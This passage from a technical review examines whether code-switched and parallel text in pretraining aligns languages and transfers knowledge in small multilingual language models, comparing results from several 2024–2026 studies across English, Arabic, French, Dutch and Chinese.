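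Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did something close to this. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks, and wrote many short documents about each one. They mixed these into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters, so that each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts and fitted a line to the results. If a fact appeared $m$ times in language A and $n$ times in language B, the predicted share of correct answers in A is

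$$a = c + pm + qn,$$

where $c$ is the share with no exposure, $p$ is the gain from each exposure in A, and $q$ is the gain from each exposure in B. The transfer score from B to A is $100 \times q/p$. It is 100% if reading a fact in Arabic helps with English questions as much as reading it in English does, and 0% if it doesn't help at all. In one English–Arabic model, each English exposure raised English accuracy by 0.049 percentage points and each Arabic exposure by 0.0003, for a score of 0.64%.

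Averaged over the two directions, this model scored 0.9%. Gaber and colleagues tried dictionary-based word replacement in nine settings, varying how many documents they switched and how many words they replaced in each. Scores ranged from −1.2% to 2.2%. Adding a training objective that pulled together the vectors of matching English and Arabic passages gave 2.5% at best. The 95% confidence interval for the unmodified model is −5.5% to 7.4%, so these differences could easily be noise.

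The results were very different for two copies of English that contained the same words but shared no tokens. Without intervention, the vectors of matching tokens, such as those for "music" in each copy, had a cosine similarity of about 0.01, and the transfer score was −2.6%, effectively no transfer. Substantial switching in 60% of the documents raised the similarity to 0.69 and the score to 71.8%. Giving matching tokens the same starting vectors, without any switching, raised them to 0.94 and 78.6%. This is good evidence that alignment can cause transfer, because the researchers changed the vectors directly without changing the text.

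It is much less clear that the same holds for real languages, whose words do not match one for one. Gaber and colleagues also replaced the Arabic text word by word with English vocabulary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, so that the two languages shared tokens. Transfer rose to 12.6%, but fell back to 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary so that the shared tokens had unrelated meanings. Shared meanings therefore matter, but most facts still did not transfer between the languages even with a shared vocabulary.

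The failure of code-switching in English and Arabic does not refute Wang and colleagues. Gaber and colleagues kept the invented facts out of the switched documents, so any transfer had to rely on what the model learned from other text. Recalling obscure facts is also a different ability from judging whether one sentence follows from another. The failed training objective does not show that alignment is useless either. It may not have produced much alignment, because it matched passages by their position in two translated documents, which is a rough guide to which passages mean the same thing.

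### The same question with French, German and Spanish

Wang and colleagues' removal result suggests that natural switching in web text contributes a lot to multilingual ability. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters, four for each pairing of English with French, German or Spanish. Each corpus had about 60 billion tokens of web text per language.

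To find bilingual documents, they ran a language classifier on each sentence and computed the entropy of each document's language mix, which is zero if the whole document is in one language. A large language model then checked the most mixed 5% of the corpus. It confirmed about 2% as bilingual and sorted them into three groups. Parallel documents (14%) contain translations, as in theses with two abstracts or in travel listings. Code-switching documents (72%) use two languages on related matters without translating, as in forum posts or articles with foreign quotations. The remaining 14% mix languages by accident, such as an English page with a French notice about Flash Player.

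For each pair, one model trained on everything and one on a corpus without any bilingual documents. The other two trained on the second corpus with either its parallel or its code-switching documents restored. The effect on translation was large, as measured by BLEU, a standard score of overlap with reference translations:

| Direction | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switching restored |
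|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

Parallel documents, about 0.3% of the corpus, restored nearly all of the lost performance. Without them, the models often didn't translate at all. When asked for German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Its translations were also worse when it did write German.

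Shao and colleagues conclude that code-switching documents contribute little to translation. Restoring these documents made essentially no difference for German, but for Spanish and French it recovered about 40% of the performance lost by removing bilingual documents, and Spanish-to-English scores nearly doubled. The published averages slightly understate the gain. They rise from 9.8 without bilingual documents to 12.4 with code-switching restored, but the six directions in the table average 10.3 and 13.8. Parallel documents still helped far more, though there were only about a fifth as many.

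In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) show that a model translates better when it trains on translations placed next to the originals. They trained two 1.1-billion-parameter models on the same sentences, but kept translations side by side for one and shuffled the English sentences for the other. When translating from English to Indonesian without examples in the prompt, the first model scored 22.0 BLEU and the second scored 2.0.

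On other tasks, Shao and colleagues found that bilingual documents made little difference. Removing them lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 30.4% to 27.5% in one test of question answering across languages, but raised it from 21.7% to 23.2% in another. Scores for reasoning and language understanding mostly changed by a point or two, with no consistent direction. The changes were larger in French, where accuracy fell from 52.6% to 47.9% on a paraphrase test and rose from 61.5% to 66.3% on a test of what pronouns refer to. With only one model per condition, we can't tell whether such changes are due to chance.

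Several of these tests could hardly have detected a loss, because all four models scored near the level of guessing. On German multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25%, they scored between 22.9% and 25.2%. On the German and Spanish paraphrase tests, where guessing would give 50%, they scored between 50.1% and 53.1%.

A deeper problem is that most of these tests don't require transfer between languages. A model that has read 60 billion tokens of French can learn to complete French stories from French alone, so its score might not fall even if it couldn't use what it learned in English. Shao and colleagues reply that English scores on a commonsense test vary with the model's other language (French, German or Spanish), even though the English text is the same. That suggests some influence between languages, but ordinary variation between training runs could also produce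 such differences. It would have been better to compare against a model trained only on French, or to fine-tune in English and test in French.

The retrieval results are more convincing. At layer 12 of 24, models trained on all the data found the right translation for 93.7% of sentences, and models trained without bilingual documents found it for 92.5%. Removing those documents lowered accuracy for individual words more, from 68.7% to 55.1% at that layer and from 40.7% to 19.7% at layer 6. Bilingual documents therefore improve word alignment, but sentences in these languages can align well without them. Shao and colleagues compared only models with all or none of the bilingual documents, so the effect of code-switching on retrieval can't be separated from that of parallel text.

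### What could explain the disagreement

Shao and colleagues removed much less than Wang and colleagues did. Their entropy threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 2% of a document's text being in the other language, if they used natural logarithms and the classifier is sure of each sentence. The classifier judges whole sentences, so an English sentence with one French word in it still counts as English. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) warns that sentence-level classifiers often miss such insertions. A token-level filter in that study removed about 48 million switched sentences from Indonesian web text. The corpora that Shao and colleagues treat as monolingual probably still contain many foreign words, the kind of switching the proposed mechanism relies on.

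The two studies also define "code-switching" differently. Wang and colleagues include annotation, where a translation stands beside the original. Shao and colleagues put systematic translations in the parallel group, so their code-switching group contains only documents whose content differs between languages. Rooryck and colleagues also note that this group does not match their own word-level and sentence-level switching. For example, a document in this group might be a French forum page that quotes an English song but never substitutes an English word for a French one. The finding that such documents do little for translation is therefore weak evidence about text in which translated words replace the originals.

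Script is another likely cause. English shares an alphabet and thousands of similar words with French, German and Spanish, so even monolingual pages give the model text that overlaps between these languages. English and Chinese overlap far less. Rooryck and colleagues' results also suggest this, since retrieval without switching mostly succeeded for English and Dutch but rarely for English and Chinese. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only major languages in the Latin script.

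Finnish, another language in that script, provides further evidence of alignment without added bilingual text. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four English–Finnish models of 1.4 billion parameters, with translation pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four were about equally aligned on most measures. The clearest measure, a correlation between the two languages' representations, peaked near 0.7 in every model. But it allows for any linear transformation between the languages, so it doesn't establish that translations lie close together. Leino and Tiedemann also warn that the web pages they treated as monolingual may still contain translations.

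The amount of non-English text differs even more than the script. Shao and colleagues trained their models on about 100 times as much French, German or Spanish as Wang and colleagues used of Chinese. With 60 billion tokens, a model depends less on transfer from English, and losing 2% of its documents matters less. Qorib and colleagues' models are closer to Wang and colleagues', with only a few billion tokens of Indonesian and Chinese. Placing translations side by side improved their commonsense reasoning in Indonesian but not in Chinese.

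The ratio between languages may itself affect alignment, but not in the direction that would explain the conflict. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two copies of English with separate vocabularies. The average cosine similarity between matching words was 0.02 when the copies were equally common and 0.28 when one copy made up 90% of the text. The rarer copy also benefited more from the common one when the split was uneven. If the same were true of English and Chinese, Wang and colleagues' lopsided corpus should have encouraged alignment even without code-switching. However, Schäfer and colleagues' results for real languages were inconclusive.

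Model size can't explain the disagreement, since 1.5 billion and 1.35 billion parameters are nearly the same, but it could still limit both results. When Gaber and colleagues increased model size from 360 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on about 20 times as much text, transfer of facts between English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to 5.9% without any code-switched text. Larger models may need code-switched text less, but they may also make better use of it.

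## Small trilingual models trained on text switched by a language model

A model with about 98 million parameters takes little more than two hours to train on one modern GPU, so researchers can run the controls and repeats that most studies of larger models lack. For *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck and colleagues trained 64 such models on English, Dutch and Chinese. They used eight random seeds for each of eight conditions, which differ in whether and how the text switches between languages.

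The models were an entry in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules for this year's multilingual track. Entrants get 100 million words in total and may usually train on them up to ten times. The track includes Dutch because it resembles English and shares its script, and Chinese because it does neither. Because some languages need more bytes to express the same content, the rules adjust the word counts so that 105 megabytes of Dutch count the same as 100 of English. The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), a collection designed to resemble the language a person meets while growing up.

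### How a language model wrote the switched text

Rooryck and colleagues took equal amounts of English, Dutch and Chinese text and divided each language's documents into thirds. They left one third unchanged. A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, switched words into another language in the second third and sentences in the last third. Each switched document mixes only two languages. For example, half of the switched English documents contain Dutch and the other half contain Chinese.

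For word-level switching, the prompt specified that about 25% to 45% of the content words and short phrases should be in the embedded language, that the matrix language should keep its grammar, and that switches should come only where the grammar allowed them. For example, "Rondo is a town in the US state of Arkansas" became "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas". For sentence-level switching, DeepSeek replaced about half of a document's sentences with translations, so the model being trained did not see a sentence and its translation side by side.

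The word-level text is less uniform than the prompt suggests. One published example turns the Dutch for "too late" into "te laat 太晚", keeping the Dutch and adding the Chinese after it. This kind of switching, called annotation, worked less well than replacement in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Rooryck and colleagues don't report how common annotation is in their corpus.

A program then checked every passage and rejected those that came back unchanged, contained only one language, or were less than a quarter or more than four times as long as the original. Between 78% and 89% of word-level passages passed. Sentence-level switching in Chinese documents failed about half the time, usually because DeepSeek had changed nothing or translated everything. The program could not detect wrong translations, but people who spoke English and Dutch or English and Chinese also read samples.

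The baseline corpus consists of the original versions of the passages that passed, so the rejections can't make the two corpora differ in content. The switched corpus has 2.9% more tokens. A Chinese passage could stay in the corpus if at least half of its Chinese and Latin characters were Chinese, so both corpora probably contain some natural switching, and "no switching" here means only that none was added.

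The 100-million-word budget also excludes the vastly larger body of text that DeepSeek learned from. The small models benefit from knowledge in that text through DeepSeek's translations. This weakens any comparison with a bilingual child, though it doesn't bias the test of whether good code-switched text aligns languages.

### The eight conditions

The four main conditions combine two corpora, switched and unswitched, with two ways of ordering the documents. In the shuffled order, all kinds of text are mixed. In the curriculum, an idea from earlier work on pretrained models, the model makes ten passes through the word-level third, then ten through the sentence-level third, then ten through the monolingual third. The unswitched curriculum uses the same documents in the same order, so the effect of switching can be separated from that of ordering.

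Training ends on monolingual text because users rarely want a model to write in two languages at once. A model trained only on mixed text keeps assigning probability to a language switch, which raises its perplexity on monolingual text. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, trained small English–Chinese models on 100 million words of synthetic conversations between parents and children. Perplexity on ordinary Chinese was 6.1 when each conversation was in one randomly chosen language, 16.6 when every conversation switched languages within sentences, and 23.9 when every conversation switched between sentences.

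Rooryck and colleagues added four controls, all in shuffled order. The first keeps only the word-level switching and the second only the sentence-level switching. Each returns the other switched third to its original language, so it has half as much switching as the main corpus. The third appends a complete translation to some documents, with no mixing inside either version, and drops other text to stay within the budget. It tests whether translated content alone is enough. In the fourth, a third of the documents contain random foreign words, which replace about 35% of the longer words in English and Dutch text and are inserted into Chinese text. It tests whether any mixing at all is enough.

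The table gives retrieval accuracy among 997 FLORES sentences, averaged over layers 6 to 11 and corrected for hubness with CSLS. It also gives the average score on the BabyLM benchmark.

| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching, shuffled | 78.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 46.44 |
| No switching, curriculum | 79.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 46.36 |
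| Switching, shuffled | 88.8% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 46.55 |
| Switching, curriculum | 87.5% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 46.72 |
| Word-level only | 85.5% | 48.1% | 38.5% | 46.59 |
| Sentence-level only | 86.1% | 46.6% | 37.4% | 46.70 |
| Translated documents | 86.0% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 46.56 |
| Random foreign words | 76.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 46.08 |

### What the controls reveal about the mechanism

Random variation between seeds can't explain the jump in English–Chinese retrieval, since its standard deviation was never more than two points. Dutch–Chinese retrieval rose by nearly the same amount, so the effect doesn't depend on English being one of the two languages. English–Dutch retrieval had much less room to improve.

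CKA, the cosine gap and MEXA also improved between English and Chinese, as the earlier comparison of measures showed. With the curriculum, CKA rose from 0.54 to 0.60 between Dutch and Chinese and the cosine gap rose from 0.03 to 0.10, almost exactly the same changes as between English and Chinese.

Word-level and sentence-level switching did about equally well, even though sentence-level switching never replaces individual words within a sentence. These models read up to 1,024 tokens at a time and use earlier sentences to predict later ones, so a sentence and its translation can share a context, just as "music" and 音乐 do in word-level text. For example, if "I listen to it every day" often follows "I like music", then in switched text its Chinese translation will sometimes follow "I like music" too.

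Using both kinds together worked better than using either alone, but the combined corpus also had twice as many switched documents, so it is unclear whether the variety helped or only the quantity.

Translated documents produced a little under half the gain of either kind of switching alone. Some of the benefit of switching could therefore come from seeing the same content in two languages, which Wang and colleagues' experiments did not rule out. Mixing the languages seems to add a further benefit. A model partway through an appended Chinese translation can predict the next word largely from the Chinese it has just read, whereas in switched text it often has to predict Chinese from English. The comparison is not exact, because a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the full translations, and these documents change language only once.

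Inserting random foreign words did not improve alignment, and retrieval was slightly lower than with no switching. This is strong evidence against the idea that mixed text works by blurring the boundary between languages. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that switching has to make sense both grammatically and in meaning. The random-word control doesn't quite establish that both are necessary, because random words disrupt both. A better test would insert correct translations at places where no bilingual speaker would switch. Huang and colleagues came close to this with dictionary-based switching, which lowered English–Chinese retrieval, although errors in their dictionary might also explain the drop.

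### Whether alignment lasts

In the curriculum models, retrieval improved during both switched stages and then held up through ten passes over monolingual documents. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, restarts at every stage, so the updates in the last stage were large enough that retrieval could have declined. These models finished at 61.4% for English and Chinese, only four points below the models trained on switched text until the end.

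In *PreAlign*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that alignment from another source can also survive. Like Gaber and colleagues, they used English and a copy of it with a separate vocabulary. They first trained a model to give matching words nearly identical vectors, then pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of the copy. The similarity between matching words fell at first but stayed well above the level in a model that had skipped the first step. Replacing 5% of the input words with their counterparts slowed the fall.

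Neither experiment shows what would happen in a large commercial model. Rooryck and colleagues' final stage covers only about 33 million words, ten times each. A developer who put some code-switched text at the start of a much longer training run might lose more of the alignment.

### Sharpening an alignment that already exists

Models trained without code-switching already place the right translation at a median rank of 105 out of 997 between English and Chinese, and at 121 between Dutch and Chinese. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that code-switching improves an existing rough alignment instead of creating one.

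For a rough estimate, suppose the similarities of the wrong candidates follow a bell curve. A translation ranked 105th is then about 1.3 standard deviations above their average, and it would need to be about 3.2 above to have an even chance of ranking first. The typical translation in an unswitched model is therefore already about 40% of the way to that threshold, though P@1 is only 5%. Retrieval accuracy exaggerates the effect of switching, because most of the rise in accuracy comes as translations overtake the last few competitors.

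Some of the rough alignment may have little to do with meaning. Translations often share numerals, and a long English sentence usually has a long Chinese translation. Averaged token vectors could reflect both the numerals and the length. Repeating the test on sentences without digits, with candidates of similar length, would show how much of the rough alignment remains.

### Words that were never switched

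If switching only taught the model a list of word pairs, words outside the list should not become better aligned. Rooryck and colleagues tested this by comparing words that DeepSeek inserted as foreign words with words that it neither inserted nor replaced. They paired each inserted word with one from the other group, matching them by part of speech, number of tokens and frequency, which gave 1,102 pairs. For each word, they ranked its translation among similar words in the other language.

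Switching raised the median percentile rank of the translation by 0.064 for inserted words, placing the typical translation above another 6.4% of the candidates. The rank rose by 0.045 for words that were never switched, about 70% as much. These averages include English and Dutch, whose words were already closely aligned, and most of the gain was between languages with different scripts.

Switching a word directly therefore helps that word, but most of the effect also reaches words that were never switched. A word that DeepSeek never switched can still appear next to foreign words in a switched document, so the model learns to use it to predict them. The shared layers may also carry the benefit from one Chinese word to others.

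Comparisons between the switched and unswitched models fit this second explanation. The vectors that enter the first layer are very similar in both, but the early layers represent the same words quite differently. This difference shrinks in later layers. Switching seems to change how the network processes a word more than it changes the word's input vector. However, if the models began with the same random weights, their input vectors might be similar partly because training changed them so little.

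### Large gains in retrieval, small gains on the benchmark

The evidence that code-switched training aligns these models' representations across languages looks strong, but there is little sign that the alignment improves performance. All eight conditions score between 46.08 and 46.72 on the BabyLM benchmark, which averages tests of grammar, common sense, topic classification, reading and factual knowledge in the three languages.

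Rooryck and colleagues made all six pairwise comparisons of the four main conditions and corrected for the number of tests. The only significant difference was that, with the curriculum, switching raised the average by 0.36 points (p = 0.016). In shuffled order, switching raised the average by 0.11, which is well within random variation. The best condition, switching with the curriculum, beat ordinary shuffled training without switching by 0.28, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.41). These results are not clear evidence that replacing ordinary training with the switched curriculum improves performance on these tasks.

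Rooryck and colleagues do not correlate retrieval with the benchmark, but the eight averages in the table are enough for a simple calculation. Let $x_i$ be English–Chinese P@1 in condition $i$, and $b_i$ the benchmark score. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (b_i-\bar{b})^2}} \approx 0.77,$$

which looks like good support for the second link. But the slope of the best-fitting line is only 0.0062. A rise of 60 points in retrieval goes with a rise of about 0.37 points on the benchmark. That is no more than the typical spread between seeds within a single condition.

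The correlation is also uncertain. With eight data points, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.96, and the conditions are not independent samples. The random-word condition failed to align the languages, but it also damaged the training text, which could lower the benchmark score for reasons unrelated to alignment. Leaving that condition out gives a correlation of 0.79 but cuts the predicted gain to 0.25 points. Better retrieval also doesn't always come with a better benchmark score. Shuffled switching has the best English–Chinese retrieval, but sentence-level switching alone scores higher on the benchmark even though its retrieval is 19 points lower.

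Zeng and colleagues independently found much the same thing. Switching brought English and Chinese closer together but made the models no better at either language. They correlated the similarity of word vectors with human judgments of how similar the words are in meaning. For pairs with one English and one Chinese word, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.30 without switching and 0.34 to 0.35 with it. For pairs of English words, it stayed between 0.58 and 0.60, and for pairs of Chinese words it was, if anything, slightly lower with switching. Chinese grammar scores were between 71% and 73% in every bilingual condition.

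### Why the benchmark barely tests transfer

Most of the benchmark's tasks don't require transfer, so flat scores don't count heavily against the second link. The grammar tests measure whether a model gives a correct Chinese sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, which it can learn from Chinese text. For the classification tasks, Rooryck and colleagues followed the official procedure, which fine-tunes the model on examples in one language and tests it in the same language. A model tested in Chinese therefore learns the task from Chinese examples and doesn't need to transfer anything from English. One of these tasks is XNLI, an inference test that Wang and colleagues used to measure transfer by fine-tuning on English alone.

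Alignment could still help indirectly, if what a model learned from English text during pretraining improved its Chinese. But English can add little in these models, because they were trained on as much Chinese as English, whereas Wang and colleagues' models were trained on 100 times as much English as Chinese.

The part-of-speech task is the exception, because the model trains on all three languages together. In shuffled order, switching raised the Chinese score from 89.7% to 90.6%, a difference about three times the spread between seeds. This could mean that English and Dutch examples helped with Chinese, but random foreign words also raised the score, to 90.0%, without aligning the languages at all, and every model had Chinese examples to learn from.

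Many of the tasks are also too hard for models this small. The models scored at or near chance on five of the 14 English tasks, including two that ask for the right ending to a story or description. Scores on such tasks change little with the training text, so including them in the average makes any real gain look smaller. Zeng and colleagues avoided many of these tasks for this reason. They also skipped fine-tuning, since it can hide differences that pretraining produced.

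Topic classification, on which the models do far better than chance, had the largest gain of any task when averaged over languages. In the curriculum models, the score rose from 72.3% to 74.3% with switching. This gain is larger than the average gain across the benchmark but small compared with the change in retrieval.

### Tests that do require transfer

Results can differ greatly when a test requires transfer, as Li and colleagues' experiments show. They fine-tuned their models on inference in English and tested them in the English copy. They also added invented facts about people to the English text, such as who is whose godparent, and checked whether the model preferred the true statement to three false ones in the other vocabulary, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

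| Training | Inference in the copy | Facts in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 74.9% | 26.5% |
| Switching 5% of input words | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Aligning words before pretraining | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| Both | 79.3% | 90.3% |

Aligning the words beforehand made almost every English fact available in the copy. Switching alone made little difference, but this was a mild form of switching that changed only 5% of words, and only in the input. If the input is "He plays the Klavier well", the model still has to predict "piano" after "the", and then uses "Klavier" to predict the words that follow. The two words are therefore never alternative predictions for the same position. Li and colleagues switched only the input to stop the model from mixing languages in its own writing. With ordinary switching, 4.17% of English samples contained words from the copy, compared with 0.02% when only the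 input was switched.

Alignment also spread beyond the words that Li and colleagues had aligned. When they aligned only the most frequent quarter of the vocabulary and also trained on code-switched text, the model still scored 80.2% on the facts.

The full method also helped with real languages, which are harder to align than two copies of English. In a model of 150 million parameters, accuracy on Chinese inference after English fine-tuning rose from 64.6% to 69.2%, and accuracy on the facts in Chinese from 26.2% to 53.1%. This seems to conflict with Gaber and colleagues, who got almost no transfer of facts between English and Arabic when they added an objective to pull the two languages together. Timing might explain the difference, because alignment may need to be in place while the model is learning the facts. When Li and colleagues aligned words during pretraining instead of before it,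 the score on the facts in the English copy stayed at 26.5%, and aligning them afterwards raised it to only 28.4%.

That would favour a curriculum that starts with switched text, but the idea can't be tested with Rooryck and colleagues' benchmark. They have released their models, so another team could fine-tune them on topic classification in English and measure their accuracy in Chinese. Topic classification would suit this test better than natural language inference, because the models score above 70% on it (chance is 14%) but only about 44% on XNLI (chance is 33%).

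## Small bilingual models trained on text switched with a dictionary

Rooryck and colleagues used a large language model to produce their switched text. Huang and colleagues followed the same BabyLM rules but prepared theirs without a pretrained model, using a program that swapped words from a dictionary they had built. Although the two studies used the same model architecture, vocabulary size and source of training text, English–Chinese retrieval rose about twelvefold in Rooryck and colleagues' trilingual models and fell by about half in Huang and colleagues' bilingual ones.

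### How the program chose and replaced words

Huang and colleagues trained separate models for English–Dutch and English–Chinese. Each model made ten passes over about 100 million words, divided evenly between its two languages. They trained the baseline on the unchanged text. Four other versions of the corpus had about 10% of their words switched, and they differed in which words could be switched and when.

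In two versions the program could switch any word. In the other two it switched only nouns, verbs and adjectives, because bilingual speakers mostly switch content words. The rate of switching either stayed fixed or fell during training, and the falling rate imitated children who mix their languages less as they become more proficient. With a falling rate, training had four equal phases, in which 90%, 70%, 40% and finally none of the text was open to switching. Half of the text was open on average, so the program switched about 20% of the words in it to reach the same 10% total as with a fixed rate.

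The dictionary comes from film and television subtitles, using 325,874 pairs of lines for English–Dutch and 504,020 for English–Chinese. A word-alignment tool estimates which words are translations of each other from how often they appear in matching lines. If "dog" often appears opposite "hond", the two are probably translations. When the program switches a word, it always inserts the most probable translation, whatever the context, so "bank" becomes the same Dutch or Chinese word whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep savings.

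Chinese was harder to handle because it has no spaces between words. Huang and colleagues split the Chinese subtitles into single characters, aligned those with English words, and then joined them into phrases of up to six characters where the alignments allowed it. The dictionary could also link an English word to a single character, even though many characters are only part of a word. For example, 乐 is part of 音乐 ("music") but usually means "happy" on its own. A Chinese entry also needed only two occurrences in the subtitles, compared with five for a Dutch one, so more accidental matches probably survived.

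Huang and colleagues also built their own taggers to pick out nouns, verbs and adjectives, and these mislabelled about one word in six. BabyLM's text limit includes the text used to build such tools, so they gave the switched models less training text than the baselines. The difference was probably less than a tenth of the corpus, since subtitle lines are short.

### Retrieval improved for Dutch and worsened for Chinese

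To measure retrieval, Huang and colleagues ranked 1,000 candidate sentences by cosine similarity, so guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

| Training text | English to Dutch | Dutch to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 13.9% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Fixed rate, any word | 30.5% | 32.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Falling rate, any word | 20.2% | 22.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
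| Fixed rate, nouns, verbs and adjectives | 21.5% | 22.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Falling rate, nouns, verbs and adjectives | 17.2% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Every kind of switching helped with Dutch, and the crudest kind helped most. Imitating bilingual speakers more closely, either by restricting which words were switched or by lowering the switching rate during training, gave smaller gains. Huang and colleagues suggest that English and Dutch are so alike in structure that the places where words are switched don't need to be chosen carefully. The falling rate may have done worse because some alignment faded in the last quarter of training, which had no switching. The table gives no spread between seeds, so the order of the four variants is less certain than the overall improvement.

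For Chinese, all four variants had about half the baseline's accuracy, within a fraction of a point of one another. This similarity makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop and suggests that the cause is something the variants share, since neither the choice of words nor the timing made a visible difference.

### Closer together but no easier to tell apart

In the Chinese models, switching only nouns, verbs and adjectives slightly raised the average similarity between English sentences and their Chinese translations, even though retrieval fell. The average similarity between individual words and their translations rose much more, and by more than in the Dutch models. Someone who measured only word similarity might conclude that dictionary switching works better for Chinese than for Dutch.

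Huang and colleagues found that similarity also rose between English and Chinese words paired at random. The two languages had moved closer together in general, which doesn't make a word's translation easier to distinguish from other words.

A bad enough dictionary could produce this result because, like random insertion, it would put Chinese words into English sentences where their English translations would not normally appear.

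A general shift would have left the ranking of candidates roughly unchanged, but retrieval got worse, so something must also have changed how the sentences of one language were arranged relative to each other. CKA between each switched model and its baseline shows that the English sentences kept most of their arrangement, while the Chinese sentences were arranged very differently. RSA on words gave similar results, with large changes in the English–Chinese models and small ones in the English–Dutch models. The four switched variants closely resembled each other on both measures, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the change.

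For Dutch, Huang and colleagues also examined 5,285 cognates, words with a similar form and meaning in both languages. The baseline already gave similar vectors to pairs with nearly the same spelling, such as "material" and "materiaal". Switching mostly helped pairs whose spelling differs more, such as "answer" and "antwoord". The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned more than surface resemblance.

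The effect on the cognates as a whole was small. The correlation between spelling similarity and vector similarity was 0.75 in the baseline and 0.72 in the model with fixed-rate switching of nouns, verbs and adjectives. But it could hardly have fallen far, because words with similar spellings often contain the same word pieces, and those pieces have the same vectors in both languages whatever the training text. The retrieval results are better evidence that switching aligned English and Dutch.

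### Task scores

Huang and colleagues tested all the models on the BabyLM benchmark, partly without further training and partly after fine-tuning. The table gives the range across the four variants, in points relative to the baseline.

| Models | Language tested | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Dutch | English | −0.5 to +0.4 | −0.8 to +2.4 |
| English–Dutch | Dutch | −0.5 to +0.2 | +1.6 to +5.2 |
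| English–Chinese | English | −0.7 to −0.2 | +3.1 to +7.1 |
| English–Chinese | Chinese | −4.1 to −3.7 | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The average loss of about four points in Chinese understates the loss on some tasks, because it includes many on which even the baseline was close to guessing. On the main test of Chinese grammar, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 76.0% to between 54.5% and 56.0%. On a test of how Chinese characters are built, it fell from 56.2% to about 50%. Zeng and colleagues also ran the grammar test on models trained only on English, which scored between 48% and 51%. The switched models, trained on tens of millions of words of Chinese, scored only a few points higher.

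Scores on Chinese grammar fell behind the baseline early in training and never caught up. This may matter more than the fall in retrieval. A model that can barely tell grammatical Chinese sentences from ungrammatical ones is unlikely to represent Chinese sentences well enough to match them with English ones.

The gains after fine-tuning come mostly from one task, topic classification. In the model with fixed-rate switching of any word, Dutch accuracy on that task rose from 39.8% to 72.2%, while the other six Dutch tasks improved by an average of 0.7 points. With the same kind of switching, the English–Chinese model's accuracy on English topic classification rose from 36.8% to 76.8%.

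These gains are suspiciously large, probably because the baselines did so badly. Rooryck and colleagues' models scored 72% on English topics with no switching, though they were trained on less English. Huang and colleagues report ten averages for English topics, one for each kind of training text in each language pair. Six are between 74% and 79%, three are between 56% and 60%, and one is 37%. Each average covers three seeds. If a normal run scores about 77% and a failed run about 17%, which is close to guessing, the average would be 77% with no failures, 57% with one and 37% with two.

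The published scores fit this pattern closely, although only the scores for each seed could confirm it. If it holds, three of the six baseline runs failed, compared with two of the 24 runs with switching. Switching might therefore make fine-tuning more reliable, but with so few runs the difference could also be luck. Either way, as in the trilingual study, these tasks don't measure transfer between languages.

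### Why the two studies disagree

Without switching, English–Chinese retrieval was about equally poor in the two studies, at 5.4% for the trilingual models and 5.6% to 6.9% for the bilingual ones. With switching, it reached 65.5% in one study and was about 3% in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, though existing results count against some of them.

The number of languages is an unlikely explanation. Zeng and colleagues' models had only two languages, and switching improved their English–Chinese alignment without harming their Chinese grammar. Using two languages should even have helped Huang and colleagues' models, which were trained on about 50% more Chinese text than the trilingual ones.

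Sentence-level switching can't explain much either. Huang and colleagues didn't use it, but the trilingual models trained with word-level switching alone still reached 48.1%.

Huang and colleagues also didn't switch too few words. Their target of 10% comes to about 10 million words, more than were switched between English and Chinese in the trilingual corpus. That corpus had about 11.6 million words of word-level text mixing the two languages, and the prompt asked for at most 45% of the content words to be foreign, so at most about 5 million words were switched.

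They may instead have inserted too much English into the Chinese text. As they point out, Wang and colleagues found that inserting more Chinese into English text kept improving results, whereas inserting English into Chinese helped only up to a point. Wang and colleagues used a much larger model, but their finding fits the result here, which was worse performance in Chinese but not in English.

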